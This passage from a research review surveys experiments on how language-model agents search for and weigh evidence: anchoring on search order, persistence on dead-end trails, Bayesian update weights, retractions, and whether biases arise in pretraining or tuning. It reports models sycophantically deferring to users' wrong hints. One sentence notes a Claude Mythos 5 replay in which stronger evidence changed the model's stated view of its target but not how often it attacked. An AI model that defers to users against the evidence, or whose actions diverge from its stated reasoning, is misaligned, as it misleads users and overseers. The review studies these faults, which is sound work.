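A prompt affects a model only while it is in the model's context. To make the change permanent, Jhaveri and colleagues recorded Qwen3 models playing 1,600 games with the "think in opposites" prompt, then fine-tuned models to produce the same reasoning and tests when given only the ordinary prompt. They included games the model had lost because they wanted to teach it how to explore.

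On rules that had not appeared in training, Qwen3-32B now solved 64% of games, up from 41% and about the same as the 61% it had reached with the prompt. Qwen3-8B rose from 21% to 35% after training on its own games, though chance could just about explain that improvement. It reached 59% after training on the larger model's games. Some of that gain came from learning from a better model, since training on games the larger model had played with the ordinary prompt brought Qwen3-8B to 44%.

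The training also helped somewhat in other tasks. In the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children, the player puts objects on a machine, sees whether it turns on, and has to work out which objects matter and how they combine. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 77%, compared with 86% for the untrained model with the prompt. Qwen3-8B's gains on this test were too small to distinguish from chance, but it did improve on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. When software told it that an answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times, it eventually solved 60% of the problems, up from 33% before the training.

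Qwen3-32B learned only from its own output, so it could already explore in this way but didn't do so by default. Its architecture stayed the same, so the architecture hadn't prevented it from exploring this way in this game. This experiment can't establish where the old habit came from, because fine-tuning might remove a habit whether it arose in pretraining or in post-training. The models also learned by imitating better tests, whereas some other teams have rewarded models for accurate beliefs.

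### The order of search results

Most working agents look for evidence by searching documents. To study this, Xiao and Yu (2026) of Amazon Web Services built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question and a collection of very short documents, in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. An agent can run a search, which returns up to three titles with snippets, and can open a document to read it in full. They tested ten models.

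One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Of the 20 documents in that world, three name Ines Ashdown, the right answer, two name Maren Morrow, the wrong answer, and 15 are irrelevant. The first page of search results always contains one document of each kind. Xiao and Yu changed only whether the document with the right answer or the one with the wrong answer appeared first.

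Agents gave the wrong name more often when the wrong document came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. When the models received all the evidence at once, without having to search, the order had a detectable effect on only one of the ten, Qwen3-Next (7.5 points).

GLM-5 declined to choose a name in 91% of its runs with the wrong document first, so its low figure doesn't mean that it resisted the anchor. In the 17 runs where it did choose, it gave the wrong name at least 15 times.

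Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol seem to have gone wrong at different points. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened a document with the right name in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong name in those runs, and nearly all its errors came from runs in which it had not opened such a document. Sol opened a document with the right name in 193 runs but still gave the wrong name in 69% of them.

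The agents could make only three tool calls, so these results don't establish that Opus 5 stops looking too soon or that Sol ignores what it reads. An agent that searches once and opens two documents may end up with one document supporting each name, and then it has no reason under Bayes' rule to prefer either. In one recorded run, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched and read this way, found one document for each name, and reported that its sources conflicted. In that world, the wrong name comes from the symposium's own bulletin and the right one from somebody's recollections, so a careful reader might lean towards the wrong answer.

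Sol may therefore have been breaking ties in favour of whatever it saw first. This is still anchoring, but it is a milder fault than ignoring decisive evidence. The comparison with models that received everything at once is also imperfect, because those models could count three documents against two. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the two conditions differ in how much evidence was available as well as in the need to search for it. A cleaner comparison would give the non-searching models only the documents that a searching agent had opened.

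### Starting on the wrong trail

People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which is called the sunk-cost effect. To look for something similar in agents, Xiao and Yu started them on a wrong trail. In one world, the agent has to find the organisation founded by the curator of the Norwick Trials. The right trail goes through a visiting delegation to Dagny Hollman and her company. The trail through the organising committee leads nowhere.

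Some agents began with a made-up history of ten searches along the dead-end trail, others with ten irrelevant searches of about the same length, and others with no history. Xiao and Yu then checked whether the agent ever switched to the right trail. Without a history, every model switched every time. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs after the irrelevant searches but in only 23.5% after the dead-end ones. Of the other eight models with complete results, seven switched less often after the dead-end searches than after the irrelevant ones, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected.

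Agents in the April study seldom recovered from a failed run, possibly because the run had used up their materials. In this experiment, the made-up searches didn't count towards the agent's budget, so the content of the history must be enough to keep some agents following a bad approach. But the effect was small for most of the models.

Describing the earlier searches as a previous assistant's rather than the agent's own also made no detectable difference. "Sunk cost" may therefore be the wrong name for the effect, because in people it depends on having made the investment themselves. The agents seem to have continued whatever was already under way in the text they were given. If so, a scaffold could help by starting a fresh history when a line of search has failed.

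### A wrong hint from the user

In another set of worlds, the user suggested a wrong answer: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Three documents from the time supported the right person and three later ones supported the person the user named, so an attentive reader had grounds to prefer the right answer.

Xiao and Yu recorded whether each agent opened a document that contradicted the hint and what it answered afterwards. In some runs, they told the agent to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering.

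| Model | Accuracy lost because of the hint (points) | Opened contrary evidence, without and with the hint | Gave the wrong name after opening it, with the hint | Accuracy regained with the instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 75.5%, 20.5% | 12% | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5%, 33.0% | 0% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 58.0%, 25.5% | 6% | 23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 74.5%, 67.5% | 45% | −10.5 |
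| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5%, 73.7% | 25% | 30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3%, 74.4% | 18% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | 73.5%, 75.0% | 0% | none detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | none detected | 76.5%, 77.0% | 0% | not tested |

The two GPT-5.6 models lost most of their accuracy because they searched differently. The name suggested in the hint appeared in 15% of Sol's searches without the hint and 68% with it. The search tool matches keywords, so a search for that name mostly returns documents that mention it. A better search tool, which is part of the scaffold, might have prevented some of this loss without changing the model.

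Sol opened contrary evidence in 66 of the runs with a hint and didn't give the wrong name in any of them. In the symposium worlds, it gave the wrong name in 69% of the runs in which it had opened a document with the right one. A general inability to use contrary evidence can't explain both results. The results most likely differ because the documents in this experiment gave a reason to prefer one answer, whereas a limited search in the symposium worlds could leave Sol with equal support for different answers.

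MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 still opened the contrary documents almost as often as before, but they were more likely to give the wrong name. This is closer to what the April study calls evidence non-uptake, so the same hint can impair different stages of the work depending on the model.

With the instruction to look for contrary evidence, Sol regained 40 of the 42 points it had lost. GLM-5 gained about 30 points although it hardly opened more documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used or reported what it read. But MiniMax M2.5 opened contrary evidence more often and became less accurate. Another instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate answer, lowered its score by 12.5 points. Even without a hint, MiniMax often gave the wrong name after opening the right document, so reading more may have given it more evidence to misjudge. Developers who add such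 an instruction should therefore check how it affects the answers, not just how many documents the agent reads.

The experiment can't separate confirmation bias from trust in the user. A user's opinion is some evidence, and correct hints improved accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points. When Xiao and Yu instead asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed little, and for GLM-5 it rose. This suggests that deference to the user caused much of the harm. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent that knows nothing about a fictional world has little reason to believe its own first guess.

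### When repeated runs settle down

None of these measures shows when an agent settles on an answer. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of that moment inside the network. They ran Llama-3.1-70B with the ReAct scaffold on 100 questions from HotpotQA, ten times each. Many of these questions require facts from more than one encyclopedia article. At each step they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the text so far. If the hidden states at step four were similar across a question's ten runs, the agent had in some sense reached the same point each time.

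Questions with more similar hidden states also had less variation in the number of steps the agent took (correlation −0.35). The correlation was −0.65 in Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 in Phi-3-Medium. So the similarity of hidden states does contain information about how stable an agent's behaviour is.

The retrieved text explains much of this, because the model will have similar hidden states in runs where it reads the same thing. Overlap in retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for the overlap, the hidden states added no detectable predictive power. Agents whose behaviour is stable because they have all read the same pages may be using their evidence well.

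Stability also doesn't mean that the answer is right. Mehta and Datta found that hidden states were about as similar for questions the agent usually got right as for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. The two groups averaged 0.90 and 0.93, a difference that could be chance. On the harder half of the questions, hidden-state similarity didn't even predict stable behaviour.

The comparison between right and wrong answers is weaker than it seems, because it used a strict text match to score them. By that standard, the agent failed 23 of the 100 questions in all ten runs, so its accuracy was at most 77%. In a later experiment with 100 HotpotQA questions and a more lenient match, the same unmodified agent was right 92% of the time. If the questions were the same, many of the "wrong" answers were probably correct answers in different words, and one would expect the two groups to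 look alike.

In that later experiment, Mehta and Datta added a sentence at step three telling the agent to commit to a strategy. The number of steps then varied 28% less than when they added meaningless filler of the same length. It varied 15% less than with the unmodified agent, but that difference could have been due to chance. Encouraging commitment did not noticeably change accuracy, which was between 90% and 92% in all three conditions.

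But nothing in these runs was designed to change the agent's answer, so commitment could do little harm. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting a correction, the behavior that would make its commitment premature. They could test for it by inserting a document that contradicts the agent's answer after its runs have settled, then comparing how settled and unsettled agents respond.

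### The same model in different tasks

If neglecting evidence were a fixed trait of a model, a model that did badly in one of these tasks should do badly in the others. Sol's results already count against this. So do the results of the untrained models that played both of Jhaveri and colleagues' games:

| Games solved, ordinary prompt | Number game | Blicket test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, immediate answers | 33% | 64% |
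| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 21% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% | 41% |

Llama 3.3 was one of the weaker models in the number game and one of the best at the Blicket test. DeepSeek's model, a Llama model trained further on long written reasoning, did better than Llama 3.3 in the number game but solved only about half as many Blicket games. Reasoning had a similar but much smaller effect on Qwen3-32B, which did better with it in the number game and slightly worse in the Blicket test. Testing these models on only one of the games would have led to the wrong conclusion about how reasoning affects them.

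The results for gpt-oss-120b differ just as sharply between the two studies. In the April study, it made the most untested claims and revised its beliefs least often. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, it came second of the 12 models, solving 68% of its games, and 53% of its tests conclusively refuted its guess at the time. The *FALSIFYBENCH* word game requires a hypothesis and a test in a simple format on every turn, whereas the April study's ReAct scaffold required a format that the model often got wrong. The format may explain only part of the difference, because the tasks also differ in many other ways.

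Accuracy still depends on the model. Given the same tools, documents and wrong hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy, while the GPT-5.6 models lost more than 40 points. The difference must come from how Anthropic and OpenAI built these models, but we can't tell from these results whether it comes from pretraining or post-training.

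## Experiments on how models update when given evidence

Researchers can rule out poor searching as the cause of a wrong answer by giving the model all the evidence and measuring only how much its belief changes. These experiments have led to two seemingly contradictory complaints, that models stick to what they have already said and that they give in too easily when somebody disagrees.

### Separate weights for the prior and the evidence

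To measure how a person or a model departs from Bayes' rule, researchers write the rule in logarithms, give the prior odds and the likelihood ratio separate weights, and estimate the weights from many answers:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) credits this approach to the economist David Grether, who published it in 1980. A model that follows Bayes' rule has a = 1 and b = 1. A model underweights the evidence if b is below 1 and the prior if a is below 1. Psychologists call underweighting the prior base-rate neglect.

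In the earlier example, the agent gives ion A a probability of 80% and then gets a result ten times as likely under ion B. The logarithm of its prior odds is 1.39, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is −2.30. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the sum is 1.39 − 1.15 = 0.24, which corresponds to odds of about 1.26, or a probability of 56%. The agent still favours A, although the correct probability of A is 29%.

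| a | b | Probability of A after the test | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29% | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56% | evidence underweighted |
| 1.83 | 1 | 56% | prior overweighted |
| 0.5 | 1 | 17% | prior underweighted |
| 1 | 2 | 4% | evidence overweighted |

Two different errors give 56%, so you can't tell from a single answer which one occurred. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) makes the same point about people who revise their beliefs too little. An experimenter has to vary the prior and the strength of the evidence separately to estimate the weight given to each.

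In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) tested how three OpenAI models update on evidence. They reused an experiment in which somebody secretly picks one of two bingo cages and draws a few balls from it. The subject knows the mix of balls in each cage, the chance that each cage was picked, and the balls drawn. In one version the subject chooses the more likely cage, and in another it states a probability.

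| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that agree with Bayes' rule | 59% | 78% | 86% | 82% |
| Variation in stated probabilities explained by the correct ones | 1% | 42% | 88% | 64% |

GPT-4o gave the prior and the evidence almost equal weight, and its typical stated probability was nearly correct. GPT-4 gave more weight to the prior when it chose a cage, but more to the evidence when it stated a probability. The models' written reasoning showed that GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior and that GPT-4 usually had the right rule but got the algebra wrong. These are mostly calculation errors. A model that avoids them may still misjudge an error message or a spectrum, where nobody supplies the likelihoods.

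*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models with evidence that contained no numbers. In one example, the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" comes before "My favourite author is". The researchers measured how much the first sentence shifted the model's odds between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. They compared this shift with the likelihood ratio, calculated from the probability the model gave the sentence after each author's name. The slope of the actual shifts against the expected ones estimates b, with a fixed at 1.

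All the models had only been pretrained, and all had slopes below 1. In the main results, the slopes ranged from 0.30 for a small Falcon model to 0.48 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. The Qwen slope is close to the b = 0.5 of the ion example. But the method probably exaggerates the underweighting, because the expected shifts are noisy and noise in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a slope. The slopes were also lower where the model assigned the evidence sentence a lower probability. Still, the result fits with Laubrock's finding that the other weight, a, was also too low in pretrained models.

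### The same evidence in another form

A stated probability doesn't show how firmly a model holds it. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest that a coin is fair, but the next toss should change the estimate much more after two tosses than after forty. To measure this firmness, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open models the results of some coin tosses, then of 16 new ones, and calculated how many new tosses would carry the same weight as the earlier belief. For a belief based on 64 tosses, the answer should be 64.

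With all 64 toss results written out, the models' beliefs reflected the equivalent of 20 to 53 tosses of evidence, depending on the model. With a one-line summary of the same counts, the range was 9 to 151. Models with up to 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion.

Suppose a summary reports 48 heads in 64 tosses, and only 4 of the next 16 tosses are heads. A model's estimate of the probability of heads should fall from 74% to 65%. A model that treats the summary as worth 9 tosses would drop to about 44% and seem easily swayed. A model that treats it as worth 151 tosses would stay at about 70% and seem stubborn. In this example, neither error comes from sycophancy or commitment to an earlier answer.

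When the models reasoned first and wrote the counts down, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. However, they also followed a written count that was wrong. If the same happens outside coin tossing, a scaffold that replaces old results with a summary, even an accurate one, could change how strongly an agent resists new results.

### A model's own answer and an adviser's

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and University College London, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second prompt then reported another language model's answer and accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The other model was fictional, so the researchers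 could set both its answer and its accuracy.

They also controlled whether the model could see its own first answer. In half the trials they replaced that answer with "xx". They had recorded the model's initial confidence from its token probabilities, so they could calculate what its confidence should be after the advice. For Gemma 3 12B, the average errors were:

| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
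|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its first answer again raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21. The repeat gave it no new information, so any increase means too much confidence. When the adviser's answer was withheld, the model never changed a first answer it could see. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer in 85% of trials if the first answer was hidden and in 39% if it was visible.

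The small error in the bottom right cell is misleading, because two large errors partly cancel there. After subtracting the boost from seeing the first answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that disagreement reduced confidence by twice as much as it should have. With the first answer hidden, it did so by about 2.6 times as much, while agreement had nearly the right effect. (These ratios compare changes in probability, not in log-odds, so they aren't values of b.)

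The model gave weight even to worthless advice. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-way question is only guessing, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the advice should not change anyone's mind. With its first answer hidden, the model switched more often than not whenever its initial confidence was below 77%. For an adviser who was right 60% of the time, the threshold should have been 60% but was 92%. A confidence of 92% means odds of 11.5 to 1, so the model treated advice with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if the ratio were about 11.5. A large b could explain the second result but not the first, because b multiplies the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The disagreement must therefore have affected the model regardless of how informative it was.

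Kumaran and colleagues also tested why the model stuck to answers it could see. When they replaced its answer with a wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, the model corrected it about three-quarters of the time, so it wasn't just copying. The effect disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed its answer in 33% of trials with the answer shown and 31% with it hidden. Bayes' rule implies the opposite pattern, in which another model's answer has some influence because it is new information and the model's own repeated answer has none.

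GPT-4o showed both errors. o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but OpenAI doesn't release the token probabilities needed to test it for the other error. Both models are now old, and the required answers were a few words long.

### Sycophancy as too large an update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence warrants, even when the user's opinion is counted as evidence. In terms of the regression, a sycophantic model gives the user's statement too large a likelihood ratio.

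In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate the reasonable part of a model's shift towards an opinion from the sycophantic part. The models they tested estimated how a negotiation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a custom was acceptable in a given country. After seeing a piece of evidence, each model gave a probability under three versions of the prompt: one with no opinion, one with the opinion of a named third person, and one with the same opinion from the user. They measure sycophancy as the change in log-odds from the third person's version to the user's.

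| Average change in log-odds | Third person's opinion added | Same opinion from the user instead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

A change of 1.16 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.2 and would move a probability of 50% to 76%, and a change of 0.07 would move it to 52%. So the smallest model followed its user and ignored everybody else, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was barely sycophantic by this measure. GPT-4o mini moved mainly because someone had an opinion, and whose opinion it was made little difference. Even giving the user's opinion extra weight may be partly reasonable, since the user could know more about the situation than a stranger the model knows only by name.

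*BASIL* also measures whether sycophancy makes a model less consistent. The models stated their priors and likelihoods, and Atwell and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate what each posterior should have been. Without any opinion in the prompt, the models' stated posteriors typically differed from the calculated ones by about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral. Adding the user's opinion changed this gap by 6 points or less in every model, and narrowed it in two. Inconsistency with their own stated probabilities was a much bigger problem for these models than deference to the user.

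The calculated posterior also leaves out the user's opinion, so this measure counts any response to the opinion as an error, even though the study starts from the premise that an opinion is evidence. Atwell and colleagues found that the opinion increased the error when a model had already moved too far and reduced it when the model had moved too little. This is mostly arithmetic, because they looked at cases where the opinion had raised the probability. But it means a sycophantic model can end up near the right probability by accident.

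They then fine-tuned the smallest Llama on its own most consistent answers. The extra effect of an opinion being the user's fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model now treated the two sources almost alike, partly because third-person opinions swayed it more.

### When support is withdrawn

Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested what happens when one reason for a conclusion disappears and another remains, in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still the right choice because B has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate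 has the highest score, so the answer should change.

Ten open models all answered the initial question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93% of the time when the answer should change, but only 47% of the time when it should stay the same. The team fine-tuned five of the models on examples of the same task, with these results:

| | Answer should stay: before, after training | Answer should change: before, after training |
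|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62%, 99% | 56%, 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91%, 99% | 97%, 99% |

The two Qwen models changed their answer almost automatically, and the larger one was worse. Llama hardly had this problem. Results were more mixed on three harder sets of questions, two about logical inference and one about keeping track of a changing situation. On the last set, models were slightly worse at changing an answer than at keeping one.

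Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped only a little. In the candidate task, it raised accuracy by 9 percentage points when the answer should stay the same, while a general request to be accurate raised it by 7. Across all four tasks, the gains were 3 points and 1 point, respectively. Having the models write a brief reason first helped much more, raising the ten-model average in the candidate task from 47% to 75%.

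Training worked best, but the gains were narrow. After training on the candidate task, the models improved by only 2 to 6 points on average in the other tasks when the answer should stay the same, and Llama got 11 points worse in one of them. The models' architecture evidently doesn't stop them from responding correctly to a withdrawal in this format, but the training may have taught them little more than how such questions work.

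The models may also have misread the request. In some written answers, a model treated a candidate as eliminated when the user had withdrawn only that candidate's priority, and so compared only the other two. Misunderstanding what the user retracted could produce the same wrong answer as failing to weigh what remains.

### Does the source replace the evidence?

Models may weight a statement by its source rather than by how well it distinguishes between the hypotheses. This would explain both the complaint that they give too much weight to their own earlier answers and the complaint that they give too much weight to objections from others.

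Several results suggest that a model's response to information depends on its stated source. Gemma 3 12B treated the same visible answer differently depending on whose it supposedly was, and the Llama models did the same with an opinion. In Xiao and Yu's search tasks, a wrong guess from the user did far more damage than a hypothesis the agent had stated itself. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found a milder effect in newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. He introduced the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the second wording reduced the models' average movement in the right direction by 2 to 9 percentage points, out of roughly 16 to 29.

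It is sensible to give hearsay less weight, and Jhang makes no claim about how much less. But in some of the set-ups, hearsay also made models update in the wrong direction more often, which giving it less weight can't explain. Jhang cites an earlier test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

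Other results show that models respond to the diagnostic value of evidence as well as its source. Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate. In the coin experiment, the source stayed the same and only the form of the evidence varied, but this changed the weight some models gave it severalfold.

Park and colleagues' withdrawal experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the other results. When an adviser's answer was withheld, Gemma 3 12B never abandoned an answer it could see. In the withdrawal experiment, it could also see its earlier answer and nobody disagreed with it, but it gave the wrong answer in a quarter of the cases where it should have kept the right one. The model seems to have treated the loss of one supporting reason as evidence against the conclusion.

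The source of the evidence therefore explains part of the contradiction, and the form of the evidence and how the model interprets the request explain more of it. None of these experiments gives a model the same statement, with the same stated reliability, attributed in turn to the model itself, the user and a tool. The tool condition matters most for agents because they get most of their evidence from tools. An agent's history also contains many of its own earlier conclusions, and tool results are seldom phrased as disagreement. If Kumaran and colleagues' results carry over, one would expect agents to keep their conclusions when tool results contradict them, even if they quickly change their answers when a user disagrees.

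### From single answers to long runs

The probability a model states may not be the belief it acts on, and different ways of asking can reveal different beliefs. Llama 3.1 8B followed a written record of coin tosses fairly well when it predicted the next toss, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. But when Li, Wu and colleagues asked the three smallest models for an explicit estimate, the slopes were between 0.02 and 0.32. Imran and colleagues warn that the token probabilities they measured may also not correspond to beliefs that guide a model's actions. In Anthropic's replays of Claude Mythos 5, stronger evidence changed what the model wrote about its target but not how often it attacked.

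Results from longer tasks are mixed. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes games in which models decide whether to convict a defendant over three rounds of evidence. The models discounted weak later evidence that contradicted stronger earlier evidence, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, studied conversations of 10 to 50 sessions and found that the models that adapted most to the user also drifted with the user, while those that stuck to facts missed times when the user had genuinely changed their mind. But that benchmark measures how well models track the user's beliefs, not how they revise their own.

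*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studies a task closer to the work of a scientific agent. Models searched for the best candidate over several rounds of data, and prior information about the problem helped them surprisingly little. They could have been relying on that information for too long or abandoning it too soon. To distinguish these, the researchers had another model read the reasoning and estimate the beliefs at each step, then checked whether the changes in belief were predictable. A rational agent's current belief should not predict its next change of belief, because an agent that could foresee the change should already have made it.

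The models overwrote most of their prior information in the first step, and their later updates were better calibrated. These results ruled out the possibility that the models were clinging to their priors. In the regression, the first step would appear as a value of *a* well below 1, the opposite of what we would expect from an agent that settled on its hypothesis too early.

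## Comparing pretraining with post-training

Most of the models in these experiments had been through both pretraining and post-training, so their faults could have come from either stage. Researchers separate the effects of the two stages by testing a model before and after post-training, or by giving different pretrained models the same post-training.

### Biases before and after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with tuned versions on biases known from psychology. One was the certainty effect, in which people prefer a sure gain to a gamble that pays more on average. Another was belief bias, in which people judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises.

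Each question has a biasing version and a neutral version, and one option that a biased person would pick. The bias score is the difference in how often a model picks that option in the two versions. A model that picks it in 90% of the biasing versions and 70% of the neutral ones scores 0.20.

| Score before and after tuning | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.29 |
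| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00, 0.21 | −0.03, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04, 0.65 | 0.03, 0.39 | 0.05, 0.31 |

The team concluded that tuning either introduces such biases or amplifies them. Results for a third bias, the decoy effect, were more mixed.

A bias score near zero doesn't always mean good judgement. On the decoy questions, pretrained GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever it was. A believable conclusion also can't mislead a model that can't follow the argument, and the more accurate GPT models had higher belief-bias scores.

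Pretrained Mistral may also have had a bias that the test didn't reveal. When the researchers added a few unrelated sample questions to its prompt, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, the model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 without any change to its parameters. The tuned version scored about the same, at 0.29. The other pretrained models still scored low with sample questions.

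### Swapping the instruction data

Two years later, part of the same team argued in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) that the biases come mainly from pretraining. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instruction data. Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, consists of conversations with an assistant. Flan, which Google had used to make Flan-T5, is a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. They tuned each model on each dataset three times with different random seeds, which change such things as the order of the training examples, producing 12 tuned models.

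They scored every model on 32 biases, 30 of them from a benchmark of management decisions. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asks a manager what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The biasing prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model shifted in the direction people usually do.

A model's 32 scores define a point in a 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases are close together. If the instruction data creates the biases, the models tuned on Tulu-2 should be near one another whichever pretrained model they started from. If pretraining creates them, the OLMo models should be near one another whichever data they were tuned on.

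The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits the points. For each model, it compares the average distance to the other models in its group (a) with the average distance to the models in the other group (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The average over all models is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 if models are no nearer to their own group than to the other. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groupings averaged 0.014. Only the result for pretrained models was statistically significant. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without using their origins also reached 0.104.

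So the pretrained model matters more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same pretraining were on average only about 11% closer together than models with different pretraining, and for instruction data the difference was about 4%.

The published scores also allow the kind of variance calculation used to separate the effects of models and scaffolds. Across the 12 models, the pretrained model accounts for about 20% of the variation in bias scores, the instruction data for 13%, the pairing of the two for 11% and the random seed for 56%. Chance alone would produce about 7 percentage points of each of the first three shares. The seed's share is larger than the other three combined, although Itzhak and colleagues call its effect moderate.

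Individual biases followed different patterns. These are averages over the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Conservatism (updating too little) | −0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
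| Confirmation bias | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Belief bias and the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision, depend almost entirely on the pretrained model. Together they account for about 40% of the pretrained model's share of the variation. Loss aversion depends on the instruction data, since in both models it appears with Tulu-2 but not with Flan.

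The results are less informative for the biases that most resemble agents' faults. The study treats any score between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero, and all the averages for confirmation bias and escalation of commitment are in that range. These models had hardly any confirmation bias, so the experiment can't show where it comes from. Anchoring does seem to depend on the pretrained model, although one of the three T5 models tuned on Tulu-2 showed none.

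### How much the swap can show about pretraining

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining data. T5 is larger and has a separate network for reading the input, whereas OLMo uses the same network to read and write. "Pretraining" in this experiment therefore means everything fixed before tuning, including the architecture.

A second comparison largely avoids this problem. Itzhak and colleagues scored six models that other groups had made by tuning Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B on either Tulu-2 or a set of shared ChatGPT conversations. The two pretrained models are similar in size and design. Grouping the six models by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 when they were grouped by instruction data. This agrees with the main result, but six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even the best grouping would rank first by chance one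 time in ten, so a test that shuffles the labels could not meet the usual 5% significance threshold.

The word "planted" also suggests that the biases exist before tuning, but the study mostly assumes this. Its tables give pretrained scores for only three biases, all between −0.03 and 0.09. OLMo's belief-bias score on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53 after its original tuning, meaning that the tuned model rejected invalid arguments far more often when their conclusions were unbelievable than when they were about made-up things. On valid arguments, tuning moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50.

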